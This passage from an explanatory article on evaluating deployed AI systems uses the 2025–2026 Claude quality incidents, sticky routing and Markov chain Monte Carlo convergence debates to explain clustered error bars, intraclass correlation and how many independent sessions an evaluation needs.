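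Two other bugs overlapped with this one. A wrong setting on some servers occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. A fault in a compiler, the software that translates programs into chip instructions, sometimes excluded the model's most probable next token. The same prompt could then work in one request and fail in the next, so repeating requests would have been a better way to detect this fault than sticky misrouting. Anthropic received complaints about all three bugs at once, and the symptoms differed between platforms and seemed to have no single cause.

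Anthropic's evaluations did not show the decline that users were reporting. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes two of the company's explanations: Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. Anthropic has since said that it will run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. That should help with faults like the routing error, which a test can't find if it runs only on correctly configured servers.

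### A switch that stayed on

Claude normally keeps its earlier reasoning in the conversation history, so it can look up why it made a particular edit. On March 26, 2026, Anthropic changed Claude Code to clear old reasoning one time when a session had been idle for more than an hour, because this made the session cheaper to resume. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that, after the idle hour, a bug made the program clear the reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session and keep only the most recent block. If the user sent a message while Claude was in the middle of using a tool, Claude lost even its reasoning from the current turn.

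This works like a switch that is off at the start, turns on after the first idle hour, and stays on. If a session has $n$ turns and the user resumes it after that hour at turn $\tau$, the share of affected turns is

$$\frac{n-\tau+1}{n}.$$

In a 100-turn session, a long lunch break before turn 11 affects 90% of the turns, while one before turn 91 affects 10%. A session without a long break has no affected turns. The average over all sessions might be 20%, but very few sessions would be close to that figure.

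The switched state was absorbing, because a session that entered it stayed there until the session ended. If sessions ran forever, all of them would eventually switch, as in the earlier chain without recovery, but real sessions are short enough that some end before switching.

Claude's behavior also changed from turn to turn after the switch. It kept working but retained less and less of its reasoning for the approach it had chosen, which users noticed as forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. The bug also stopped the service from reusing stored computations, and Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected. Neither symptom clearly pointed to an idle hour as the cause.

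### Why internal use and evaluations missed it

The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and Anthropic employees using Claude Code in their work. It appeared only in sessions left idle, which testers usually have no reason to reproduce. An evaluation that works through its tasks without an hour's pause will never trigger the bug, however many times it runs. The earlier formula for the chance that $K$ runs all miss a component, $(1-w)^K$, assumes that the test runs come from the same ensemble as real use. Here the affected sessions had a positive weight $w$ among customers but zero weight in such a test.

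Employees' sessions were not a fair sample of customers' sessions, because many employees used different builds of the program. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug harder to find. One changed how the servers queued messages and ran only inside the company. The other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which incidentally suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when engineers tested the public build. After the investigation began, finding and confirming the cause took more than a week.

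Two other changes made Claude Code worse in the same period. On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default *effort*, the setting that controls how much the model reasons before it answers, from high to medium. Its tests showed slightly lower performance at medium effort, but the company misjudged whether users would accept it. On April 16, Anthropic added an instruction limiting the length of replies to the *system prompt*, the text that the operator places before every conversation. Several weeks of tests found no loss from this instruction, but a broader set of evaluations later included one with a 3% drop. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) concludes that internal tests caught none of the three problems, which is a little too harsh for the effort setting.

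### Three changes that looked like one vague decline

Each change affected different sessions at different times. The table shows what two hypothetical users of Opus 4.6 would have experienced. One left the effort setting at its default and never took a long break, while the other always chose high effort and resumed sessions after lunch.

| Dates in 2026 | Default effort, no long breaks | High effort, long breaks |
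|---|---|---|
| March 4–25 | Less reasoning | Normal |
| March 26 – April 6 | Less reasoning | Earlier reasoning lost after a break |
| April 7–9 | Normal | Earlier reasoning lost after a break |
| April 10–15 | Normal | Normal |
| April 16–19 | Shorter replies | Shorter replies |

For most of March, these two users would have disagreed about whether anything was wrong, and after that they would have reported different symptoms. Anthropic, which received such reports from many users, writes that the combined effect looked like "broad, inconsistent degradation" and that the early reports were hard to tell apart from normal variation in feedback.

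An overall average can hide a fault that affects only some sessions. If a fault lowers the success rate by 20 percentage points in a tenth of sessions, the overall rate falls by only 2 points. A company that tracks only the overall rate might attribute this drop to chance, even though the product has become much less reliable for the affected users.

Honest measurements can also easily disagree. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, reports that the head of the security company TrustedSec said his team had measured a 47% fall in the quality of Claude's code. Anthropic's evaluation found a 3% fall, but it tested only the new instruction, while TrustedSec tracked defects and completed tasks in its own work. Neither figure estimates the decline for an average user.

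InfoQ describes a much larger independent audit, in which Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool uses and found that Claude had shifted from studying code before editing it towards editing straight away. A record of this size can show convincingly that behaviour changed in those sessions. But if the sessions all came from one team, with its own projects and settings, they amount to a single run for judging how other teams fared.

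### How much of the variation lies between runs

These incidents show that fixed quantities exist in live services, but not how large they usually are. One estimate comes from *Lexical Persistence Without Semantic Entrenchment in AI Agent Communities* (Lin, Chang and colleagues, 2026), a study of the first eight weeks of MoltBook, a social network where all the members are AI agents. The study compared MoltBook with PTT, a Taiwanese forum for people, and measured *semantic drift*, or how much the use of words changes from one period to the next. Among the 4,020 agents with enough text, differences between agents accounted for 47.0% of the variance in drift (95% interval 43.7% to 50.5%).

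If this share were ρ, one agent's history, however long, would provide no more information about agents in general than about 2.1 ($1/0.47$) independent observations. Following one agent for years and finding that its language hardly drifts would therefore reveal little about whether MoltBook's agents tend to drift. Slightly more than half of the variance lies within agents, so a single week is also a poor guide to the agent it comes from.

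The true ρ is probably lower than 0.47. Each agent's average contains noise, and with few observations per agent, this noise looks like a difference between agents. With $n$ observations each, the measured share is about

$$\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{n}.$$

Even if the agents were all alike, the share would be $1/n$. Lin and colleagues required text from at least four of the eight weekly periods, so $n$ was probably between 3 and 8. Solving for ρ then gives about 0.2 to 0.4, so one agent's history is still worth at most 2.5 to 5 independent observations.

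The share for people on PTT was also 0.470. Lin and colleagues take this to mean that agents differ from one another about as much as people do, as a share of total variance. However, PTT's record covers 171 months, so its members may have had more observations each and less noise in their averages. If so, equal shares would not mean equal values of ρ. The absolute variance was 5.84 times as large on MoltBook. If the between-agent part reflects real differences, estimating average drift with the same precision takes nearly six times as many agents as people.

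The limit of $1/\rho$ holds only for a stationary process. A standard test did not rule out that MoltBook's overall drift was non-stationary, though with 44 daily comparisons the test had little power. If the whole site was changing, an agent active in its first month would differ from one active in its second because of the date alone. Drift in word use is also very different from success at a task, for which ρ could be much higher or lower.

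Public chat logs provide a second estimate, and here the researchers could check where the correlation came from. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) examined how often users question an answer, either by asking for evidence or by disputing it. A language model labelled the users' replies in 368,644 relevant exchanges. Users questioned 28.7% of answers. The intraclass correlation within conversations was 0.207, so a conversation of any length provides at most as much information as five independent observations about how often users in general question answers.

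Users who had just questioned an answer were 25.5 percentage points more likely to question the next one than users who had accepted it. In the two-state chain, this difference is λ, the persistence. If the whole effect came from such a chain, 1,000 exchanges would give as much information as about 590 independent ones. Biswas and Lin compared exchanges within the same conversation to separate carry-over from fixed differences between conversations. The association fell to −2.9 points overall and was +3.9 points in conversations with at least ten relevant exchanges. This method tends to underestimate carry-over in short conversations, but correcting for this raised one estimate only to 7.6 points, still far below 25.5. Most of the apparent persistence therefore came from stable differences between conversations.

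The task probably explains some of these differences. Among conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, Biswas and Lin identified the 10% in which users questioned answers most often. That group included 14.0% of the conversations that began with a request for technical help, but 5.2% of those about writing.

### What can stay fixed in a log

The quantities in this table can each stay the same for a long stretch of a deployment log.

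| Fixed quantity | How long it may last | How it can affect results |
|---|---|---|
| Server | Most of a conversation | One server has a wrong setting or a weaker model |
| Software build | Until the next update | One version has a bug that others lack |
| Experiment arm | As long as the test runs | The company tries a change on some users only |
| System prompt | Until the operator edits it | An instruction makes every answer shorter |
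| Stored memory | Until somebody deletes it | A mistaken note influences every later session |
| User | The whole account history | One person writes clearer requests than another |
| Task | A conversation or a project | Some code is much harder to repair |

NVIDIA's *Sticky Routing* documents a feature that chooses a stronger or weaker model for a conversation and then deliberately keeps using it, partly so that the service can reuse earlier computations. The feature identifies a conversation by its system prompt and first user message, so an evaluator who sends the same prompt in 50 new conversations may not get 50 independent runs. They may all go to the same model as long as the router still stores its first choice.

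The choice of supplier can also affect every request a customer makes. *KBF* (2026) tested platforms that resell access to other companies' models by comparing their answers with those expected from the advertised model. It flagged 7 of 28 endpoints (the addresses to which customers send requests) as inconsistent, though the answers alone cannot show why. The method can also detect a supplier that sends only some requests to a substitute model, but its simulations assumed that each request has an independent chance of going there. With sticky routing, which keeps sending a customer's requests to the same place, an auditor whose first request reaches the advertised model may miss the substitute.

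Users often do not know they are in an experiment. In April 2026, some visitors to Anthropic's pricing page saw that the $20-a-month plan no longer included Claude Code. Nolan reports that the company later said this was a test on about 2% of new sign-ups. A copy of the page saved that week would be an accurate record of only one version.

A log can also contain far fewer users than its size suggests. Schessl (2026), in *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, analysed 11,639 pairs of turns from 202 conversations with four people, one of whom supplied 79.1% of the pairs. If users differ, averaging over these pairs is about as informative as averaging over 1.5 equally active users. Schessl found 65 statistically significant associations when treating all turns as independent, but 30 of them were no longer significant in an analysis that kept whole conversations together. That analysis still treats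 two conversations with the same person as independent. The same correction made little or no difference on three public collections of human dialogue, so the size of the problem depends on the data.

### Changes over calendar time

Quantities that are fixed within each run but vary between runs make parallel runs differ on the same day. A model update that reaches everybody at once changes all the runs together and breaks stationarity, as in the earlier example of a model replaced halfway through a log. To tell these apart, an evaluator can compare many users on one date, then similar users on different dates.

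Undisclosed changes seem to be fairly common. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour and recorded the probabilities that each model gave to its first output token. Over more than four months, they found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. At that rate, a three-month log from one endpoint has about a 19% chance of containing at least one change. The rate ranged from zero to 2.2 a year across providers. The method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware or software, and the two providers who answered questions about suspected changes declined to give details.

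Tschisgale and Wulff reported daily and weekly rhythms in a fixed version of GPT-4o, while Chauvin and colleagues found no change in the same version during an overlapping period. These results are compatible because Tschisgale and Wulff also found no lasting upward or downward trend, and Chauvin and colleagues compared successive blocks of 24 hourly samples, which largely cancels out a daily rhythm. The log of someone who only works on weekday mornings can still look steady despite such a rhythm.

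Many real changes combine fixed differences between users or conversations with a change over time. In August 2025, a conversation sent to the wrong server stayed there, and the load-balancing change on August 29 made this more common. A gradual rollout has a similar effect, because each user has either the old version or the new one, while the number of users with the new one grows over a few days.

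Users and their tasks may also change. In October 2025, the team behind OpenAI's coding agent Codex investigated complaints that it had become worse. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the team found a combination of smaller problems and shifts in behaviour over time, some of which new features had encouraged, but no single large cause. If people start giving an agent longer and harder tasks, its failure rate can rise even though the model stays the same.

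### What a log cannot show without random assignment

When two groups in a log have different failure rates, the log alone cannot establish that the known difference between the groups is the cause unless sessions were assigned to the groups at random. With the idle-session bug, for example, sessions that people resume after an hour are probably longer than others and involve more difficult work, so they might fail more often even if the program had no bugs. Comparing the turns before and after the break in one session removes differences between users, but the later turns also have more text in the context, which can itself lower performance.

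A router that assigns tasks to models by difficulty can make the better model look worse. Suppose a strong model fails on 20% of hard tasks and 2% of easy ones, and a weak model fails on 30% and 5%. The router sends the strong model 90 hard tasks and 10 easy ones, and the weak model 10 hard tasks and 90 easy ones. The strong model then fails on about 18% of its tasks and the weak one on 7.5%, although the strong model is better at both kinds. An analyst who knows which tasks were hard can correct for this. But the log may not contain the information the router used to estimate difficulty, and collecting more of the same data would make the comparison more precise without correcting it.

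Nolan reports that some customers cancelled their subscriptions during the 2026 incident. If users with the worst sessions are the most likely to leave, the average for the remaining users improves even if nobody fixes the system, and the log doesn't show what would have happened to those who left had they stayed.

Published incidents also do not show how often such faults occur. *FailureAtlas* (2026) describes *silent failures*, in which a system returns a wrong answer that passes every standard health check. These failures rarely enter bug trackers or incident reports, because ordinary monitoring checks for crashes and error messages. Both Claude incidents became known because many users complained. A fault that affected fewer people, or produced plausible mistakes that nobody checked, might never have led to a public account.

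Chance sometimes creates a natural experiment. In August 2025, the content of a request may have had little to do with whether it went to the wrong server. If so, comparing misrouted conversations with others from the same platform and hour would give a fair estimate of the harm. Only Anthropic had the server records needed to make that comparison.

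## When an average over a log is valid, and how to design for it

Most evaluators don't have server records like Anthropic's. They have a log and an average over it, and they can sometimes influence how the next log is collected. Whether the average is valid for their purpose depends on how the sessions in the log started and what they want to know.

Take an assistant in which one session in ten is faulty. A faulty session fails on 20% of requests, every other session fails on 0.1%, and a session stays faulty or healthy until it ends. The overall failure rate is

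$$0.1\times0.2+0.9\times0.001=0.0209,$$

or 2.09%. Nine single-session logs in ten show about 0.1%, however long they are, and the tenth shows about 20%. After a million requests in a healthy session, the usual 95% interval runs from 0.094% to 0.106%, while the true mean is about 21 times as high. The between-run variance is 0.00356 and the within-run variance 0.0169, so ρ is 0.174, and the $1/\rho$ limit makes an endless session worth fewer than six independent requests.

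### When the average answers the question

For a question about one run, that run's time average is the right figure. Someone halfway through a healthy session who only wants to know how the rest of it will go should therefore use 0.1%. That figure no longer applies when the user opens a new session, which has a 10% chance of being faulty, or if the current session changes, as Claude Code sessions did after an idle hour.

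An evaluator can also answer the wider question from a single log if they know that the process is ergodic and the log is much longer than the mixing time. Suppose that faults come and go within a session, so that at each request a healthy session turns faulty with probability 0.001 and a faulty one recovers with probability 0.009. A tenth of all requests still fall in faulty spells, but now every long session averages 2.09%. The mixing time is 128 requests, so a log of 10,000 covers nearly 80 mixing times, but the standard error is still 0.85 percentage points, six times what the usual formula gives. Reducing it to 0.1 points takes about 730,000 requests.

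Geyer's *Introduction to Markov Chain Monte Carlo* recommends getting a valid error bar from such a log by cutting it into 20 to 30 long blocks and treating the block averages as independent observations. Each block must be long enough for the correlation between steps to fade. Geyer's example has a persistence of 0.99, the same as the sessions here that break and recover. Blocks of 500 steps showed no significant correlation with one another, but blocks of 50 gave a variance estimate less than a third of that from a more careful method.

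The method fails completely if the fault never clears. The blocks from a healthy session then all give about 0.1%, so the error bar is too small. No test on one run can detect the other components, so evidence that faults clear has to come from elsewhere, such as code that picks a new server every few hundred requests.

Without such knowledge, the evaluator needs a log that pools many independently started sessions, in the same proportions as the use they care about. A hundred sessions of 100 requests each estimate the 2.09% with a standard error of 0.6 points. That is much larger than the usual formula gives, but it measures error around the right mean.

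The proportions can go wrong without anyone choosing a biased sample. Suppose that users give up on faulty sessions after 10 requests on average and stay in healthy ones for 50. The share of failures among all logged requests is then

$$\frac{0.1\times10\times0.2+0.9\times50\times0.001}{0.1\times10+0.9\times50}\approx0.0053,$$

or 0.53%. That is the right figure for an engineer who wants to know what share of current traffic fails. For a customer who will open one new session and has to finish a fixed amount of work in it, the expected rate is still 2.09%. Averaging each session first and then averaging across sessions gives the customer's figure.

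Dependence between sessions can also be easy to miss. If a hundred sessions read the same memory file and that file determines whether they fail, they count as only one run.

### Counting sessions instead of requests

If 10% of sessions are faulty, an evaluation needs 29 independent sessions to have at least a 95% chance of including a faulty one. The chance that none of $K$ sessions is faulty is $0.9^K$, which is 5.2% for 28 sessions and 4.7% for 29.

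Including one is not enough to measure the failure rate precisely. Even if all 29 sessions are very long, the standard error of the overall mean is 1.1 points, more than half the mean. Reducing the standard error to 0.2 points takes about 890 long sessions.

Now suppose that the evaluator runs $K$ sessions and none of them is faulty. The largest share $p$ of faulty sessions that is compatible with this result, at the 95% level, satisfies

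$$(1-p)^K=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p\approx\frac{3}{K},$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 30 clean sessions of 10,000 requests each, up to 10% of sessions could still be faulty. An evaluator who put the 300,000 requests into the formula instead would get 0.001%, which is too low by a factor of 10,000.

This bound requires a sensible definition of a faulty session. With 100 requests per session, a threshold of five failures separates faulty sessions from healthy ones almost perfectly. A threshold of one failure would misclassify many long healthy sessions, because a healthy session of 1,000 requests has a 63% chance of containing at least one. Very short sessions can cause the opposite error, since a faulty session has about an 11% chance of getting through 10 requests without failing.

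### Error bars clustered by session

Once a log holds many sessions, the error bar has to reflect how they differ. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, adapts a method from the social sciences called clustered standard errors. If $s_{i,c}$ is the result of request $i$ in session $c$, $\bar s$ is the overall average and $n$ is the total number of requests, the formula for a large log is approximately

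$$\text{SE}=\frac1n\sqrt{\sum_c\Big(\sum_i(s_{i,c}-\bar s)\Big)^2}.$$

The inner sum counts how many more failures a session had than an average session of its length. If failures were independent, the deviations being summed would mostly cancel within each session. When failures cluster, some sessions have large totals, and squaring gives those totals a lot of weight.

In a log of 100 sessions with 100 requests each that matches the example exactly, ten faulty sessions have 20 failures each, nine healthy sessions have one, and the remaining 81 have none. That makes 209 failures in 10,000 requests. An average session has 2.09 failures, so each faulty session exceeds the average by 17.91, and sessions in the other two groups fall short by 1.09 and 2.09. The squares of these differences add up to about 3,572 over all 100 sessions. The square root is 59.8, and dividing by 10,000 gives a standard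 error of 0.60 percentage points, compared with 0.14 from the usual formula.

Miller's clusters are groups of related questions rather than sessions, but their effect can also be large. On the reading test DROP, where many questions concern the same passage, an Anthropic model's standard error was 1.34 points with clustering taken into account and 0.44 without. On another reading test, RACE-H, clustering raised the standard error by only 10%. No general correction factor exists, so an evaluator has to calculate the clustered error from the data.

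Clustered standard errors cannot make up for having too few sessions in a log, because the formula measures only the differences between the sessions in that log. With a single session, the deviations from the average always add up to zero, so the formula gives a standard error of zero. With ten sessions, there is a 35% chance that all are healthy, in which case the clustered error is also tiny.

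The right error bars for a log can also depend on what is being estimated. NIST's *New Report* shows this for benchmark scores, where the usual interval is too wide for accuracy on a fixed set of questions but valid for accuracy on similar questions in general. In the example, the standard error is 0.13 points for the average failure rate of these 100 sessions and 0.60 points if the estimate is meant to apply to new sessions.

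Existing statistical methods are enough for this. *evalci* (2026) describes a software library that calculates clustered standard errors for language-model tests and notes that every method in it is decades old.

### Estimating ρ from repeated measurements

Before planning a larger study, an evaluator needs a rough estimate of ρ, which requires at least two results from each of many sessions. For sessions of equal length $n$, the calculation is as follows.

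1. Compute the variance of the results within each session and average these variances over the sessions. This estimates $\sigma_w^2$, and gives 0.0171 for the log above.
2. Compute the variance of the session averages, here 0.0036.
3. Subtract $\sigma_w^2/n$, the part of that variance which comes from noise within sessions. The remainder, 0.0034, estimates $\sigma_b^2$.
4. Divide $\sigma_b^2$ by $\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2$, which gives a ρ of 0.17.

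Mustahsan and colleagues leave the subtraction out of the formula they print for agent benchmarks. This matters little with their 64 attempts per question, but with sessions of 10 requests, leaving it out would overstate the between-run variance in the example by 47%.

The overall average does not indicate ρ. NIST compares two sets of reasoning questions, one about small tables of data and the other about whether arguments are logically valid. A group of language models averaged roughly 83% on each set. The table questions differed more from one another than the argument questions did, and results on any single table question were more consistent, so repeating a table question adds less information.

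When ρ is high, an evaluator can skip repeats that would add little information. *PHYSDESIGNBENCH* (Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) ran one agent three times through 26 engineering tasks, such as designing optical circuits. The average score varied little between passes (mean 0.316, standard deviation 0.011), and the intraclass correlation, with tasks as the groups, was 0.93. The 78 attempts are therefore worth only about 27 independent ones for estimating how the agent would do on new tasks of this kind. Scores on some tasks still varied considerably between passes, so repeats remain worthwhile for anyone who cares about one of those tasks.

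Like the clustered error, an estimate of ρ does not account for faulty sessions that are missing from the sample. If a pilot study includes no faulty session, the estimate will be near zero, and the evaluator may conclude that one long session is enough. The 3/K bound can be used to check that conclusion.

### Fresh restarts and random assignment

A restart gives a new draw only of the things it resets. For anything that might stay fixed across restarts, such as the memory file or the server, the evaluator has to decide whether to reset it, randomise it or accept that the result applies only to its current value.

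In the flight-delay study, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka gave every run its own container, a sealed-off working environment, and carried nothing over between runs. Each of the four machines ran all six pairings of agent and model, so a slow machine could not make one pairing look worse than another. The researchers could not control the servers that hosted the models, whose software and load may have changed at any time.

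Their follow-up compared two models but did not randomise when or where each one ran. The same agents scored 0.0091 higher with a larger model than with a smaller one, a difference of 7.1 standard errors. But the runs with the smaller model had all taken place the day before, on other machines of the same type. If the hosting service worked better on the second day, that would explain part of the difference, and the standard error does not cover that possibility. The larger model may well be better, but alternating the two models on the same machines over both days would have made the comparison more convincing with little extra work.

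Suppose the fault in the running example comes from one bad server in ten. A tester opens 100 fresh sessions from one account, and sticky routing sends all of them to the server that handled the first. The log then has 100 sessions but only one random draw of a server, and there is a 90% chance that the server is a good one and the log shows 0.1%. Assigning a server at random to each session gives 100 draws.

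The tester could go further and choose a random server for each request. That reduces ρ to 0, so an estimate of the mean from 10,000 requests has a standard error of 0.14 points. But every session then fails on about 2% of requests, whereas real customers get either 0.1% or 20%. So although randomising by request is best for estimating the mean, randomising by session is best for finding out how much the failure rate varies between sessions.

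If the tester knows the list of servers, an even better design is to send 1,000 requests to each of the ten and average the results. Because the sample includes every server, the choice of servers adds no uncertainty, and the standard error is 0.13 points. The tester can also identify the bad server from the log. This method works only if the server is the real cause, and if the servers carry unequal traffic, the tester has to weight each one by its share.

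When comparing two versions of a system, it can help to keep some conditions the same on purpose. If both versions answer the same questions on the same server in the same hour, whatever affects them equally cancels when the evaluator subtracts one score from the other. In Miller's example, two models' scores on individual questions have a correlation of 0.5, and comparing them question by question reduces the variance of the difference by a third. This more precise result applies only to that server and hour, so the evaluator should repeat the comparison on several other servers and at several other times.

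Evaluators sometimes lower the temperature so that repeated answers agree, but this does not necessarily make the test more informative. Miller warns against it unless the lower temperature is the one they want to study. In one of his examples, the probability of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. At temperature 0, each question is answered either always correctly or always incorrectly, and the variance between questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4. The randomness within each question has become a fixed difference between questions, which further attempts at the same question cannot average out.

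### How long each run should be

For a given total number of steps, more runs are always at least as good as longer ones. For benchmark questions, Mustahsan and colleagues report that, with typical variances and 400 attempts in total, 100 questions with four attempts each give a standard error 68% lower than ten questions with 40 attempts each.

In practice a new run costs something to start. Somebody has to set up the environment, load the data or create an account. Let $c_{\text{run}}$ be the cost of starting a run and $c_{\text{step}}$ the cost of one step. A budget $B$ pays for $K=B/(c_{\text{run}}+n\,c_{\text{step}})$ runs of $n$ steps, and the variance of the overall average is

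$$\frac1K\Big(\sigma_b^2+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{n}\Big)=\frac1B\,(c_{\text{run}}+n\,c_{\text{step}})\Big(\sigma_b^2+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{n}\Big).$$

Multiplying out the brackets leaves two terms that depend on $n$. One is $n\,c_{\text{step}}\sigma_b^2$, which grows with the length of the run, and the other is $c_{\text{run}}\sigma_w^2/n$, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, so the best length is

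$$n^*=\sqrt{\frac{c_{\text{run}}}{c_{\text{step}}}\cdot\frac{\sigma_w^2}{\sigma_b^2}}.$$

In the example, $\sigma_w^2/\sigma_b^2$ is 4.74. If starting a session uses as much of the budget as 20 requests, the best session length is $\sqrt{20\times4.74}\approx10$ requests. The table shows what is possible with a budget equivalent to 12,000 requests.

| Requests per session | Sessions | Requests in total | Standard error |
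|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 571 | 571 | 0.60 points |
| 10 | 400 | 4,000 | 0.36 points |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 0.61 points |
| 1,000 | 11 | 11,000 | 1.8 points |
| 11,980 | 1 | 11,980 | 6.0 points |

The plan with the most requests gives by far the worst estimate. Sessions of 5 and 20 requests both give a standard error of 0.38 points, so the exact length matters little near the best value, and a rough guess at ρ is good enough for planning. The best length grows slowly, with the square root of the starting cost. If starting a session cost as much as 2,000 requests, the best length would be about 97 requests.

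The formula assumes that noise within a session is independent from request to request, and that early requests are as representative as later ones. If the evaluator has to discard a warm-up period, $c_{\text{run}}$ should include it. The formula minimises the error of a mean. An evaluator who instead wants to classify individual sessions as faulty or healthy would want somewhat longer sessions.

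When $\sigma_b^2$ is zero, the best run length is infinite, so a single long run is the most efficient design, provided it is long enough.

### Several simulation chains or one

Statisticians have argued about this choice for decades in *Markov chain Monte Carlo*, where ergodicity is normally guaranteed. This method draws samples from a probability distribution that is too complicated to sample directly. A program takes a chain of random steps under rules that make the long-run frequencies of the states it visits match the distribution. The designer normally makes sure that the chain can reach every relevant state from every other, so all runs share one long-run average, and the only worry is that a run may be too short to come close to it.

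Gelman and Rubin (1992), in *A Single Series from the Gibbs Sampler Provides a False Sense of Security*, showed that a single chain can look converged when it is not. They simulated a model of a magnet, a 100 by 100 grid of sites that each point up or down and tend to line up with their neighbours, and recorded how strongly neighbouring sites agreed. In a plot of the first 500 steps, a chain that started from a random pattern looked settled after 300, but the agreement kept climbing and seemed to settle only after about a thousand. A second chain, which started with all sites aligned, also looked settled over 2,000 steps, but at a higher value. The gap between the two values showed that at least one chain had not converged, which neither plot showed alone.

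Their remedy, which Gelman and Rubin (1992) develop in *Inference from Iterative Simulation Using Multiple Sequences*, is to start several chains from widely scattered points, discard the first half of each and compare the variation between chains with the variation within them. In a recent form of the statistic, $B$ is the variance of the chains' averages, $W$ is the average variance within a chain, and

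$$\hat R=\sqrt{\frac{B+W}{W}}.$$

If the chains agree, $\hat R$ is close to 1. Gelman and Rubin originally accepted values up to 1.1, but later work lowered the threshold to 1.01 or less, as Margossian, Hoffman and colleagues (2021) recount in *Nested R̂*.

An evaluator can also calculate $\hat R$ for a set of sessions. For many long sessions, $B$ approaches $\sigma_b^2$ and $W$ approaches $\sigma_w^2$, so $\hat R$ approaches $1/\sqrt{1-\rho}$. In the running example this limit is 1.10, almost exactly the old threshold, even though one session in ten fails 200 times as often as the others. The newer threshold of 1.01 corresponds to a ρ of about 0.02, so sessions can pass it and still differ enough that one endless session is worth no more than about 50 independent requests. A threshold strict enough for simulation may therefore be too lenient for deciding that one log is enough.

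In the same year, Geyer (1992) argued in *Practical Markov Chain Monte Carlo* for basing everything on one long run. Disagreement between several runs shows that they are too short, but he writes that "no comfort should be taken" from agreement. His example is a distribution shaped like a witch's hat, with a wide flat brim and a narrow peak. A chain on the brim finds the peak only when nearly all its coordinates line up, which becomes exponentially unlikely as the number of coordinates grows, so many short chains can all miss the peak and agree on the wrong answer. In the later handbook chapter, Geyer calls comparing chains "worse than useless" when nobody knows where the hidden regions are, because it creates false confidence. He adds that some simulations looked settled for weeks before they reached a new region, and that anyone who thought hundreds of runs were necessary could not have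 let each one run that long.

A note at the end of the 1992 paper undermines some of this confidence. Geyer had run Gelman and Rubin's example for a million steps, seen no sign of trouble and concluded that their method had raised a false alarm. After writing his reply to the published discussion, he discovered that he had programmed the wrong model. The chain had no stationary distribution to converge to, and the million steps had not shown this. Starting one of the variances at a millionth would have revealed the fault, though Geyer doubts that anyone would have tried this without already suspecting a problem.

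Each side was right about the other's weakness, and later work has made the choice less stark. Whitt (1991), in *The Efficiency of One Long Run Versus Independent Replications in Steady-State Simulation*, had already found that for several standard models, such as queues, a moderate number of runs is about as efficient as one long run, and had ruled out only large numbers of very short runs. Vats and Knudson (2021), in *Revisiting the Gelman–Rubin Diagnostic*, used better variance estimates in $\hat R$, which makes the decision to stop a simulation more stable.

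Margossian and colleagues consider thousands of short chains run in parallel. The averages of short chains vary a lot even when the chains no longer depend on where they started, so $\hat R$ can stay high when nothing is wrong. Margossian and colleagues therefore start several chains from each of a number of points and compare the average for each point instead of the averages of single chains. Averaging over the chains from one point reduces the noise but keeps any lasting effect of the starting point.

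For AI systems, the argument favours several runs over one long run. Geyer's claim that one run is enough if it is long enough depends on ergodicity. Designers of simulations normally build this in, but evaluators of deployed agents can seldom assume it. In the running example, no single run would be long enough. Geyer's warning about agreement between runs still applies, and the 3/K bound quantifies it. Even if twenty sessions agree, a fault could still occur in about 14% of sessions.

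Comparing sessions also misses any cause that all of them share. $\hat R$ misses differences between sessions that leave the average unchanged, such as whether failures come in bursts, so the evaluator has to repeat the comparison for each quantity that matters, for example the longest streak of failures.

Scattered starting points also need more care here than in a simulation. An ergodic chain's starting point eventually stops affecting its behavior, so Gelman and Rubin can choose extreme starting points without distorting the final average. But starting a session on a faulty server affects the whole session. If a tester deliberately starts half of the sessions on the server they suspect, the plain average is 10.05%, and they must reweight the two groups to get the correct 2.09%. Extreme starting points are useful for finding faults, but an accurate mean requires representative or correctly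 weighted ones.

### When restarting removes the behaviour of interest

A serious objection to restarting the agent so often is that some behaviour takes a long time to develop. Notes accumulate, early mistakes compound, and an agent that runs a shop may derail only after hundreds of messages. An evaluator who keeps restarting the agent will miss this behaviour and will measure only how the agent behaves when new, however precise the estimate.

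Suppose we change the running example so that every session starts healthy and has a 1 in 10,000 chance per request of becoming permanently faulty. A test with 10,000 fresh sessions of 10 requests each would measure a failure rate of about 0.11%, with a standard error of 0.01 percentage points. But if real sessions last 5,000 requests, 39% of them are faulty by the end, and the average failure rate across all sessions is 4.3%. The test's estimate would be too low by a factor of about 40, and adding more 10-request sessions would reduce the standard error without correcting the estimate.

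The solution is to keep the restarts but make each run as long as the use it represents. The same 100,000 requests can be split into 20 sessions of 5,000. Their average is imprecise, with a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, but it centres on 4.3%. A single session of 100,000 requests would not work instead, because it would almost certainly turn faulty early and spend most of its time at 20%. The formula for the best run length still helps to divide a budget, but only among lengths that let the relevant behaviour develop.

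Simulation theory supports this compromise. Glynn (1995), in *Some New Results on the Initial Transient Problem*, proved that a few long runs eventually give better estimates than many shorter ones if the analyst does not delete the start-up period. Deleting that period makes sense for a service that runs for months without a restart, but not for an assistant that people start fresh every morning, because the early requests are part of what they experience.

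Long runs should start on different days. If they all start on the same day, a decline in the third week could come from the agents' growing notes or from a change the provider made that week. Starting a few new runs each week separates the two causes, because the log then contains agents of different ages on any given date.

Copying agents partway through a run can save much of the compute. An evaluator could save the state of several agents, including their notes, after a month of work and then run ten copies of each, much as Margossian and colleagues start several chains from each point. If copies of the same agent behave alike but differ from copies of another, the saved state probably explains the difference. But the ten copies of an agent share their first month, so they count as one run for a question about new agents.
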